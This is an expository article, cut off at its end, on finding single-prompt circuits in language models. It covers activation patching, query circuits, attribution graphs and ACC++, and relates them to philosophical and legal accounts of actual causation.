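# Single-prompt circuits as explanations of what caused a language model's output

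## What does it mean to ask what caused one particular output?

A single-prompt circuit is a small part of a language model's network that reproduces, or nearly reproduces, the model's answer to one prompt when researchers disable the rest. Finding such circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning in which researchers try to identify the algorithms that trained networks run. Most earlier work in the field was about how a model performs a whole kind of task, such as comparing two numbers. Researchers use a single-prompt circuit to address the narrower question of why the model gave a particular answer to a particular input. This is a question about the cause of one event, which philosophers, lawyers and statisticians have long treated separately from questions about what generally causes what.

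Most readers would continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and so does GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that interpretability researchers still study because it is small enough to analyze in detail. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) calls this task indirect object identification, or IOI. An IOI sentence names two people and then repeats one of them as the giver, so the right next word is the other name. The paper's test sentences come from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects.

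### The forward pass as a graph

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. One such computation, from prompt to scores, is called a forward pass. In a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, the pass begins by turning each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. This list is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each position in the text. Layer by layer, the network's components take this total as input and add their outputs to it.

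Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At the last word of the example sentence, a head gives each word so far a weight and brings over information mainly from the words with large weights. The other components are the MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron"), which transform the total at each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer. If x is the stream as it enters a layer and h₁ to h₁₂ are the layer's heads, then the stream after the attention step is

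x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x),

and the MLP layer adds a further term. At the end the model rescales the total at the last position and multiplies it by a matrix, which yields one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits. A higher logit means a higher probability, and the next token is either the most probable one or a random draw according to the probabilities.

Every component adds to a shared total and can influence any later component that reads it, so researchers draw the whole pass as a graph. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) follows the usual practice, in which heads and MLP layers are the nodes and an edge connects an earlier node to a later one wherever the output of the first feeds into the second. The paper counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. That number follows from the structure above if each head is given three separate inputs, two that together determine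 its attention weights and one that supplies what it copies. Then 31,320 edges run into heads, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the final scores.

A component here is any part of the graph that a researcher can intervene on: a head, an MLP layer, a single MLP neuron, or an edge. A circuit is a subset of these components that someone claims carries out some behaviour.

### Changing a component and measuring the difference

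Researchers can record every number in a forward pass, but the record does not show which numbers mattered. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with a good enough instrument might work out the word from the ripples, even though nothing in the pond uses it. Similarly, a researcher may be able to read a fact off a head's output even though nothing later in the network depends on that fact. To learn whether the model's output depends on a component, researchers have to change the component and see whether the output changes.

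Ablation means replacing a component's activation, the numbers it outputs, with something else. The crudest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components depend on a head's average output as a constant. They instead replaced activations with their averages over sentences containing three unrelated names. Such an average keeps the information those sentences share, such as that a name comes next, and removes what varies between them, such as which name.

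Activation patching is more precise. It replaces a component's output with the value that the same component takes on another, chosen prompt. The clean prompt is the one to explain. The corrupted prompt is a copy in which the decisive cue is missing or different, for instance "Mary and John went to the store; Anna gave a drink to", where no name occurs twice, so nothing singles out Mary. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt and stores the output of, say, one head, then runs the clean prompt with the stored value in place of that head's output. All later components recompute from what they now receive. If "Mary" is no longer the most likely next word, the answer depended on the head.

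Researchers can also patch a clean value into the corrupted run to see whether "Mary" comes back. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions test different things. Patching a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether a component was necessary to keep the answer, while patching a clean value into the corrupted run tests whether the component suffices to restore it. A patch can also be confined to a single edge, so that only one later component receives the altered value.

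To say how much an answer changed, one needs a scale. The most common is the margin, also known as the logit difference:

margin = logit(Mary) − logit(John).

Wang and colleagues measured an average margin of 3.56 in GPT-2 small across 100,000 IOI sentences, and the right name outscored the wrong one in 99.3 percent of them. Probabilities grow exponentially with logits, so a margin of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

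The margin has two advantages over the probability of "Mary" alone. It leaves out components that raise both names equally, for example by signalling that some name should follow. And because components add their results to the residual stream, their direct contributions to the margin roughly add up. Contributions to a probability do not, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that raising a logit by 2 can lift a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends the margin, partly because it can reveal components that work against the right answer. However, the margin can grow because "John" fell and not because "Mary" rose, so a patch that simply damages the model may look helpful.

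The result depends on the choice of corrupted prompt and alternative token. If the corrupted prompt makes Mary the giver, the right answer flips to "John", and patching picks out components that track who gave and who received. If it only swaps the order of the two names at the start, the right answer stays the same, and patching picks out components that track position. Patching will not pick out a component that responds the same way to both prompts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) describes a similar view of causation, on which causal claims have four places: this cause, rather than that one, brought about this effect, rather than that one. In a patching experiment, the corrupted prompt fills the second place and the alternative token the fourth. The question "What caused the model to write 'Mary'?" leaves both of these places unstated, so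 two people who fill them in differently may give different answers and both be right.

### General and single-case causation

"Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim, while "My father's smoking caused his lung cancer" is about one man, and neither claim establishes the other. The general claim can be true even if this man's tumour came from asbestos, and it could be true in a world where nobody had ever smoked. The claim about the father requires that he smoked and fell ill. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, add that a conclusion about a single case need not apply to any other, however much it matters for that one.

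Courts have to separate the question of whether something can cause a harm from the question of whether it did so in a particular case. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes a 2014 American lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that the drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs had to show first that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had caused theirs. The court found the evidence that it can cause diabetes insufficient for three lower doses but was willing to consider it for the highest, 80 milligrams. The plaintiffs put forward two women's cases as tests, and both women failed to show that Lipitor had caused their diabetes.

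Philosophers call the general kind type causation and the single-case kind token causation. The second term is awkward here because "token" also means a unit of text in language modelling. In philosophy, a token is one particular instance of a kind. For example, the sentence "the dog saw the cat" contains two tokens of the word type "the". The question of what made GPT-2 small write "Mary" on one occasion is about token causation in this philosophical sense, and the effect is also a token of text. "Single-case causation" avoids the confusion, as does "actual causation", the term used in formal theories.

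According to *From Type to Token* (2026), statistical regularities across a population support a general causal claim, while a single-case claim depends on what would have happened to the same event under different conditions. This makes single-case claims about people very hard to establish. Juanita, one of the two women in the Lipitor test cases that Dawid and Musio describe, took the drug for three years and developed diabetes. Nobody knows whether the drug caused her diabetes, and nobody can repeat those three years without it.

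A researcher can do very nearly that with a language model, because the same prompt and weights yield the same scores, apart from rounding, and the researcher can repeat the forward pass with one head altered. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) separate two questions. The first is whether changing A changes B, which experiments over a set of prompts can answer. The second is "For this input, would changing A have changed B?", and they regard claims of this kind as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Their concern seems strongest when A is a human concept such as honesty, since an edit to the activations may alter several other concepts as well. But if A is the output of one head and the edit replaces it with its value from one corrupted prompt, a single rerun gives the answer.

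Even with complete data, it is hard to say what caused one particular output. A single rerun shows what one change would have done, but there are enormously many possible changes, to single components and to groups, and their results need not agree. *What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at Go. Its makers can record every parameter and every state, but they still have no straightforward way to tell which part of the board led to one particular move. To answer that, someone has to decide which changes count and what to hold fixed while making them. Formal definitions of actual cause specify both. The best known are by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, but *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) reports that none is universally accepted.

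### From a task to a single prompt

Wang and colleagues answered the general question of how GPT-2 small completes IOI sentences. In their account, the model finds the names so far, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the remaining one. They traced these steps to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads. When they ablated the other heads, the circuit kept 87 percent of the average margin. Researchers call this kind of agreement between a circuit and the full model faithfulness. A circuit that rests on averages over many prompts of one kind is a task circuit.

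A head's average effect over many prompts can differ from its effect on any one of them. Suppose that ablating a head lowers the margin by 1 on average over a hundred sentences. It may lower the margin by 1 in each, or by 4 in twenty-five and not at all in the rest. In the second case, the head made no difference in seventy-five sentences, whatever its role in the task. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the IOI circuit prompt by prompt and found that it matched the model on average "but not for many single data points". On a few prompts it recovered tens of thousands of percent of the margin. Those extremes are probably not as bad as they sound, because the score divides by the full model's margin and becomes very large when that margin is close to zero. But scores for the middle half of the prompts also varied widely,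 and the circuit did better on sentences that begin "John and Mary" and then mention John again than on those that begin "Mary and John", like the example above.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model uses different mechanisms for different sentences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with several variants of the same task, each with its own circuit. Circuits from one variant often failed on another, and for some pairs the failure occurred in both directions, though arithmetic had no such pairs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) urges caution because circuits with different edges might still be functionally equivalent. Earlier work that year had found that different IOI templates lead to different circuits in three models, but it had not tested whether those circuits were equivalent.

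How well a task circuit describes a single prompt also depends on how finely the network is divided. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports a median reuse across a task's inputs of 88.6 percent when the components are heads and MLP layers, and 3.9 percent when they are individual neurons. A task circuit is therefore a reasonable first guess about any one prompt at the level of heads, but hardly so at the level of neurons.

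The guess is weakest when the model gets the answer wrong. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, so that both names occurred twice. The average margin fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the wrong name scored higher in 23 percent of cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small is 79.7 percent accurate on ordinary IOI prompts. (The 99.3 percent above is not comparable because it is based only on which of the two names scored higher.) An account of how the model picks the right name does not explain the runs in which it picked another, which are the ones people investigating a fault care about.

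Wu and Barez argue that task circuits do not explain why a model answers a specific input as it does, and they propose extracting a "query circuit" for each prompt from the model itself. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, circuits with 1.3 percent of the model's connections recovered about 60 percent of its performance on average. One of their reasons for wanting such circuits is that engineers need to attribute responsibility accurately when a self-driving car takes a wrong action.

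Attributing responsibility for an output requires knowing what caused it, but Wu and Barez measure how well a circuit reproduces it. Their test replaces the signals on all edges outside the circuit with values from a corrupted prompt and checks how much of the answer remains. In the run that originally produced the answer, those edges carried their ordinary signals. The test can therefore show that a circuit could have produced the output, but it leaves open whether the circuit caused it in the original run.

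## How is a circuit for a single prompt found?

Any subset of a network's edges is a possible circuit. Wu and Barez run most of their experiments on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. It has 386,713 edges, so the number of possible circuits has more than 116,000 digits. Nobody can test them all, so researchers need a faster way to tell which edges mattered on one prompt. Wu and Barez estimate each edge's effect on the answer and keep the edges with the highest estimates. Researchers at Anthropic rebuild part of the network from more readable units and add up what each unit contributed. A group at Boston University works backwards from the output and looks for what made each attention head attend where it did.

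### Scoring the edges

The natural score for an edge is its indirect effect, which is the change in the margin when activation patching corrupts that edge alone:

effect of edge e = margin on the clean prompt − margin on the clean prompt with e corrupted.

If the margin is 3 in the ordinary run and 2.2 with the edge corrupted, the edge scores 0.8. (Wu and Barez's definition subtracts in the other order, but the estimate they compute has this sign.) Everything after the edge is recomputed, so the score includes every route by which the edge's signal reaches the output. Researchers average this score over many prompts for a task circuit, but a query circuit has only one prompt.

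For IOI sentences, the corrupted prompts are like the earlier "Anna" example. For multiple-choice questions, Wu and Barez keep the options and replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" The circuit then covers what the question contributes to the choice. An earlier benchmark instead changed the option labels from letters to numbers, which Wu and Barez argue mostly picks out edges that match labels.

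The margin for these questions is the logit of the correct option minus the average logit of the incorrect ones. Because the margin averages over the incorrect options, a circuit can reproduce it without showing why the model preferred a particular wrong answer. Someone investigating such an error would do better to subtract from the logit of the answer the model actually gave, which the method allows.

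Measuring each effect directly takes two forward passes per edge. ACDC, an earlier method that measures effects directly, took about five hours on a data-centre GPU for a single IOI sentence in GPT-2 Large. Researchers can instead estimate all the effects together from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the margin changes when a signal changes slightly, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every edge. The simplest estimate, edge attribution patching (EAP), multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted signals by the gradient on the clean prompt.

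The gradient-based estimate goes wrong when the margin has levelled off. Suppose the margin rises one for one with a signal until the signal reaches 1, then stays flat. The signal is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Replacing 2 with 0 lowers the margin by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced a remedy called EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. It blends the two prompts, moving in small steps from the numbers that encode the corrupted prompt's tokens to those that encode the clean prompt's, and computes the gradient at each step:

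estimated effect of e = (clean signal − corrupted signal) · average gradient over the steps.

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives the correct effect of 1. Real signals are long lists of numbers, so the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Wu and Barez use 20 steps. The number of passes does not grow with the number of edges, and scoring takes less than ten seconds, while ACDC took hours.

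Using EAP-IG instead of plain EAP can determine whether a circuit works at all, because a single missing edge can cut off everything that depends on it. On a grammar task in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, circuits from plain EAP performed much worse than those from EAP-IG, probably because EAP missed one crucial edge, from the input to the first MLP layer.

After scoring the edges, Wu and Barez choose a circuit size, say 5,000 edges, and keep the 5,000 with the highest scores. They also tried growing the circuit backwards from the output, adding a high-scoring edge only if it feeds into something already in the circuit. The results were about as good, but building a large circuit this way took up to twelve minutes instead of a fraction of a second.

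### Why scores from one prompt are noisy

This method works reasonably well for task circuits but rather badly for single prompts. With 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, the IOI task circuit recovered roughly 65 percent of the model's performance on the whole dataset. Circuits built for individual sentences recovered less than 50 percent on average, each tested on its own sentence. Results were worse on harder questions. On astronomy questions from MMLU, EAP-IG's circuits needed about 100,000 edges, a quarter of Llama's total, to beat randomly chosen edges.

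Wu and Barez give noisy gradients as one cause. An edge that carries nothing relevant can still have a large gradient on one prompt, and so receive a high score. Averaging over a thousand prompts reduces this noise, but that isn't possible when the question is about a single prompt.

They also point out that the method scores edges one at a time, although a circuit is a combination of edges. Corrupting two edges together can change the margin by more or less than the sum of their separate effects, so the edges with the best individual scores may not work well together. More accurate individual scores would not solve this, and raising the number of steps from 20 to 1,000 did not help. Accounting for all the interactions exactly is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general.

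### Two measures of faithfulness

Before improving the search, Wu and Barez had to change how they measured success. The usual measure is the normalized faithfulness score, or NFS:

NFS = (circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

"Clean" and "corrupted" are the full model's margins on the clean and corrupted prompts. "Circuit" is the circuit's margin on the clean prompt when all other edges carry corrupted signals. A score of 1 means the circuit's margin matches the full model's on the clean prompt, and 0 means it is no better than the full model's on the corrupted prompt.

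The trouble is that nothing keeps the score between 0 and 1. One of their examples is a marketing question from MMLU with a circuit of 5,000 edges. They measured the margin in probabilities here, though their main experiments use logits. The full model's margin was 0.96 on the clean prompt and 0.53 on the corrupted one, and the circuit's was −0.13. So

NFS = (−0.13 − 0.53) / (0.96 − 0.53) = −0.66 / 0.43 ≈ −1.53.

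(The paper gives −1.57, presumably because the division came before the rounding.) The model strongly favoured the right option even without seeing the question, perhaps because of its position in the list. The circuit did worse, scoring the right option slightly below the average for the wrong options.

A high score can also mislead. On another marketing question, the margin was −0.04 on the clean prompt, −0.16 on the corrupted one and 0.10 for the circuit. The NFS is 2.15, even though the circuit leaned towards the right answer while the model leaned slightly away from it.

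Wu and Barez replace the NFS with normalized deviation faithfulness, or NDF, which measures how far the circuit is from the model in either direction:

NDF = 1 − min(|clean − circuit| / |clean − corrupted|, 1).

For the first question, the circuit misses by |0.96 − (−0.13)| = 1.09. Dividing by 0.43 gives about 2.53, which the formula caps at 1, so the NDF is 0. The second question also gets 0. Both scores seem right, though the cap hides how much worse one large miss is than another.

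A circuit with an NDF of 0.6 can have a margin below or above the clean margin. If the clean margin is 5 and the corrupted margin is 0, circuits with margins of 3 and 7 both have an NDF of 0.6, but "recovers 60 percent of the performance" describes only the first. In practice, even random sets of edges score about 0.1 to 0.2 on multiple-choice questions, so the lowest scores to expect are above zero.

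### Best-of-N sampling

Wu and Barez noticed that a circuit found by scoring edges on a rewording of a prompt sometimes worked on the original prompt when the prompt's own circuit did not. They compare this to a lottery. The scores roughly separate important edges from trivial ones, but small differences decide which edges are included, and some wordings happen to produce a good combination.

Best-of-N sampling therefore tries several circuits for each prompt. For each multiple-choice question, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, writes nine paraphrases. EAP-IG scores all the edges on the original and on each paraphrase, which gives ten sets of scores. The method builds a circuit of the chosen size from each set, runs all ten circuits on the original prompt, and keeps the one with the highest NDF. For sums and products, the paraphrases are the same numbers in a different order. For IOI, they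 are nine other IOI sentences rather than true paraphrases.

The tests on GPT-2 small used 1,000 IOI sentences. Those on Llama used 500 additions, 500 multiplications, 1,172 science questions from the ARC Challenge set, and nine subjects from MMLU. On MMLU, circuits of 5,000 edges reached an average NDF of about 0.6, which is the 60 percent recovery mentioned earlier. Plain EAP-IG needed about 200,000 edges, more than half the network, to reach the same NDF. Averaging the scores over the paraphrases did not help, possibly because it lowers the scores of edges that matter only for the original wording. In the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 5,000 edges were 0.3 percent of the network and reached an NDF of 0.4.

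Some of this gain comes from selection, because the best of ten attempts will score higher than a typical one. As a control, Wu and Barez took the best of ten random circuits. On the astronomy questions, its score stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges, so selection alone does not explain a score of 0.6 at 5,000 edges. The method still selects a circuit because it reproduces the answer, and that circuit's edges may have been scored on a different prompt.

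To test whether the edges had been selected by chance, Wu and Barez compared seven 500-edge circuits for one IOI sentence: the task circuit, one scored on the sentence itself and five from paraphrases. All seven shared 66 edges. Another 23 edges were in every circuit except the one scored on the sentence itself, so using only that sentence would have missed them. The overlap is far larger than chance would produce, which supports the idea of a common core, but more than four-fifths of each circuit lies outside it.

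The method handles one output token at a time, such as the letter of an option. The connections it finds have no labels, so an edge from a head in layer 5 to the MLP in layer 9 shows where a signal went but not what it was about. Wu and Barez can add labels afterwards with separately trained tools. In a test on gender-biased completions, those labels were more useful for reducing the bias when the circuit had a high NDF.

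### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic put the labels first. A whole MLP layer does many unrelated jobs, and even one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. They therefore train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the MLP layers using units called features. Most features are zero at any moment, and many respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital". The transcoder reads the residual stream x at each layer l and computes

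a(l) = JumpReLU(W(l) x(l)),

where W(l) is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The numbers in a(l) are the activations of the features at that layer. The imitation of the MLP output at layer l then adds up contributions from that layer's features and all earlier ones:

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) a(1) + D(2→l) a(2) + … + D(l→l) a(l).

The D matrices are also learned. The transcoder is called "cross-layer" because this sum lets a feature from layer 3 write directly to layers 3, 4, 5 and so on. Without that, the same concept often appears as a chain of near-identical features, one per layer. The transcoder is trained to match the real MLP outputs while using few features at a time. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7 percent.

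If the transcoder simply replaces the MLP layers, its errors build up. The best replacement version of an 18-layer research model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. Those prompts were harder than ordinary text because Ameisen and colleagues excluded those on which the original model was wrong or more than 80 percent confident.

To study one prompt, researchers make a corrected version of the replacement model, called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record three things: the attention patterns (how much each head attends to each position), the numbers by which the network rescales the residual stream, and the difference between each real MLP output and the replacement model's imitation of it. They freeze the first two at their recorded values and add the differences back in as constants, which become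 "error nodes" in the graph. The local replacement model then reproduces every activation and logit of the original exactly for that prompt.

This exact match is not evidence that the graph is right. A transcoder that always output zero would also match exactly, because the error nodes would carry the entire MLP output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match holds only for the one prompt, because the errors differ from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues say that the two models may use different mechanisms to reach the same activations.

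What freezing buys is simple arithmetic. With attention and rescaling fixed, each feature's input, before its threshold, is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The edge from feature s to feature t is

contribution of s to t = activation of s × connection strength from s to t.

If feature s has an activation of 2 and its connection to node t has a strength of 0.3, s adds 0.6 to the input of t. The connection strength includes every path through the frozen attention heads. Besides features and error nodes, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens and the most likely output tokens.

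One example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path goes through features that promote a particular letter, then through features that promote "DAG" as a whole.

Graphs like this start out enormous, with up to millions of edges even for a short prompt. To prune them, the method first makes all the edge weights positive and scales them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of weights, then

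B = A + A² + A³ + …

gives the total influence of each node on each other node, since A covers direct edges, A² paths of two steps, and so on. The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output. This cuts the number of nodes roughly tenfold and the number of edges roughly five-hundredfold. Because the method drops the signs, influence measures how strongly a node is connected to the output and does not show whether the node pushed for or against it.

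Even pruned graphs take a long time to read. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) reports that a graph for a short factual prompt in Google's Gemma-2-2B usually has 600 to 5,000 features, and that an experienced reader needs about two hours per prompt. Readers usually merge features with similar roles into groups called supernodes, so the final diagram reflects their judgement as well as the model's computation.

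### Checking a graph by perturbation

Because the local replacement model may work differently from the original, Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs by changing features in the original model. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one set of paths for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as expected if the paths are separate.

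They also tested the graph's predictions across 20 prompts by ablating every feature in the graph and measuring the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order. They then applied the same disturbance to the local replacement model and to the original model. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so short paths through a graph deserve more trust than long ones.

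These checks have limits. The experiments froze attention in the original model too, so they could not detect effects that work by changing where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues also note that a direct edge is almost certain to pass, because the same fixed weights produce both the prediction and the result. The real test is whether the change has the further downstream effects the graph predicts. Setting a feature to zero often had too little effect to change the answer, so the researchers set features to the negative of their original value or lower.

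Birardi and Paulo let attention change in response to their interventions. In prompts about state capitals, they suppressed the features for one state and amplified those for another, and the answer switched to the second state's capital in 72.8 percent of 2,450 pairs. Random feature sets of the same size produced the switch in 0.7 percent. They searched for the combination and strength that worked best for each pair, and the default amplification was twentyfold. The result is good evidence that the feature groups have their assigned meanings, but less direct evidence of what those features did at their ordinary strength in the original run.

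### What frozen attention leaves out

Some computations consist mainly of deciding where to attend, and attribution graphs don't explain that decision. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word and not another. Similarly, when the model picks "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially useless".

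By default, a graph includes only active features, so it can also miss features whose inactivity affected the output. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and familiar names suppress them. If the model invents facts about someone, part of the explanation may be that these features were inactive.

A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explained much of the missing attention computation. An attention head scores a word by multiplying information at the attending position by information at that word. If both are sums of features, the score is a sum with one term for each pair of features. In the war question, the heads that mattered responded to "correct answer" features on the text of option B, and moving those features to another option changed the model's choice.

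The extension uses features of the residual stream instead of the transcoder's features, so contributions through the MLP layers no longer add up in a simple way, and the contributions calculated may be accurate only very close to the original prompt. The extension is also not yet standard in public tools. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for building attribution graphs, still freezes attention and lists this among its limitations.

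### Tracing attention in a single pass

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method that starts from attention. It needs only the activations from one ordinary forward pass, without a corrupted prompt, patching or a replacement model.

Suppose that a head at position d, say the final "to" of an IOI sentence, attends to position s, the name "Mary". Leaving aside some details that vary between models, the head's score for this pair is

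score(d, s) = x(d)ᵀ Ω x(s),

where x(d) and x(s) are the residual streams at the two positions and Ω is a matrix of weights belonging to the head. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits Ω into separate channels:

score(d, s) = Σ σₖ (x(d) · uₖ)(vₖ · x(s)).

Channel k contributes a lot to the score when the stream at "to" points along uₖ and the stream at "Mary" points along vₖ. Because the residual stream is a running total, the score breaks down further into one term for each earlier component and channel. Franco and colleagues call one component's output along one channel a signal.

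The head turns its scores into attention weights that add up to 1, so a signal that raises every word's score by the same amount doesn't change the weights. A signal increases the weight on "Mary" only if it raises that word's score relative to the others. ACC++ uses integrated gradients to rank the signals by their effect on this weight. It then subtracts them in order, recalculating the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. The subtracted signals become edges in the circuit. ACC++ does this separately for signals at the attending position and signals at the words the head can attend to.

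The trace starts with the components that directly affect the answer's logit and works back towards the input, repeating the procedure for every head it reaches. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the average circuit has 85 nodes and 154 edges, compared with 205 nodes and 639 edges in the group's earlier version. After the trace, a language model proposes a short description of each signal, based on texts in which the signal is strong. A signal counts as interpretable if a statistical test finds that its description fits those texts better than random ones. In GPT-2 small, 63 percent of signals were interpretable, but only 31 percent were in Gemma-2-2B.

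The removal test concerns one head's attention, and ACC++ does not rerun the model to see whether the answer changes. Franco and colleagues did ablate some of the signals on IOI and often found a measurable effect on performance. They also report high overlap with circuits found by patching, but overlap is weak support. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90 percent of the nodes in the known IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0 percent.

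ACC++ also has a gap, opposite to the one in attribution graphs. When a signal comes from an MLP layer, ACC++ does not trace what made that layer produce it. For the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the trace in Gemma-2-2B includes an MLP layer whose output led a later head to attend to "Dallas", but not what caused the layer to produce that output.

### Circuits that cluster by prompt format

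Because ACC++ takes little compute, Franco and colleagues could trace many IOI sentences separately and compare the results. They used 15 wordings and both orders of the names, and kept the prompts that the model answered correctly. They measured how many edges and channels each pair of circuits shared, then grouped similar circuits.

GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into two clusters based on the order of the names. One cluster contained circuits for sentences such as "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", where the answer is the first name. The other contained circuits for sentences such as "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", where the answer is the second name. The wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a research model of similar size, the circuits formed more and smaller clusters based on the wording.

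The two GPT-2 clusters share many components. Both use head 9 in layer 9, which copies the chosen name to the output, but the head receives very different signals in each. In the Jack and Kelly sentence, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and the copying head responds to that mark. This method cannot work when the answer is the first name. In those sentences, the signals seem to reflect more general patterns of repetition. A language model wrote the descriptions, so they are suggestive at best, but the split between the clusters does not depend on them.

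This helps explain why the IOI task circuit fits sentences with one order of names better than the other. The methods that produce task circuits return one circuit per dataset, and as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* observes, they don't check whether the model processes all the examples the same way. A list of heads would not have shown the difference here either, because the same head appears in both clusters and only its input differs.

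### What the three methods hold fixed and change

| Method | What it holds fixed | What it changes | What an edge from A to B means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query circuit | Nothing after the edge when scoring it; when testing the circuit, corrupted signals on all edges outside it | The signal on one edge, to its value on a corrupted prompt, with the effect estimated from gradients | The signal from A to B affects the margin, by any later route |
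| Attribution graph | Attention patterns, rescaling and error terms, at their values on the prompt | Nothing while building the graph; the activations of chosen features when checking it | A contributes a certain amount to the input of B |
| ACC++ | The rest of the head's input, and everything outside the head | Signals entering one head, by removing them until its attention falls below a threshold | A helped B attend to a particular word |

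The methods also differ in what they compare the original run with. A query circuit depends on the chosen corrupted prompt, and a different prompt would give different scores. ACC++ compares the presence of a signal with its absence. An attribution graph divides up the activations of a single run and involves a comparison only when someone perturbs a feature.

The same component can therefore belong to one circuit and be missing from another, even when both circuits are correct. For example, a head's only role might be to mark "Kelly" so that a later head attends to that name. Corrupting the marking head's output changes where the later head attends, which lowers the margin, so the marking head scores high for a query circuit if the estimate is accurate. ACC++ draws an edge from the marking head to the later one. An attribution graph with frozen attention omits the marking head's contribution,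 because the later head attends to "Kelly" even if the mark changes.

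## What makes something an actual cause?

An attribution graph can leave out an attention head that a query circuit includes, because the two methods hold different parts of the network fixed. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists had already faced the same problem in cases involving fires, gunshots and thrown rocks. Their definitions of actual cause are largely rules about what one may hold fixed while changing a suspected cause.

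### The but-for test

The usual starting point is the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, calls it perhaps the most widely used test in injury cases. The idea goes back at least to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed".

The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea in 1973. The main alternative was regularity theories, which say that a cause belongs to a set of conditions that, given the laws of nature, guarantees the effect. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers, 2026) recounts Lewis's objection that such theories wrongly count side effects and would-be causes that never got to act as causes. For example, a falling barometer reliably precedes a storm, but if someone had held the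 needle still, the storm would have come anyway.

Activation patching is a but-for test. If replacing a head's output changes the answer, the head was a but-for cause of it, at least relative to that replacement. If the answer stays the same, the head may still have been a cause, because the test misses causes when something else would have produced the same effect.

Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. In this case, called overdetermination, the forest would still have burned if only one of them had been missing, so by the but-for test neither caused the fire.

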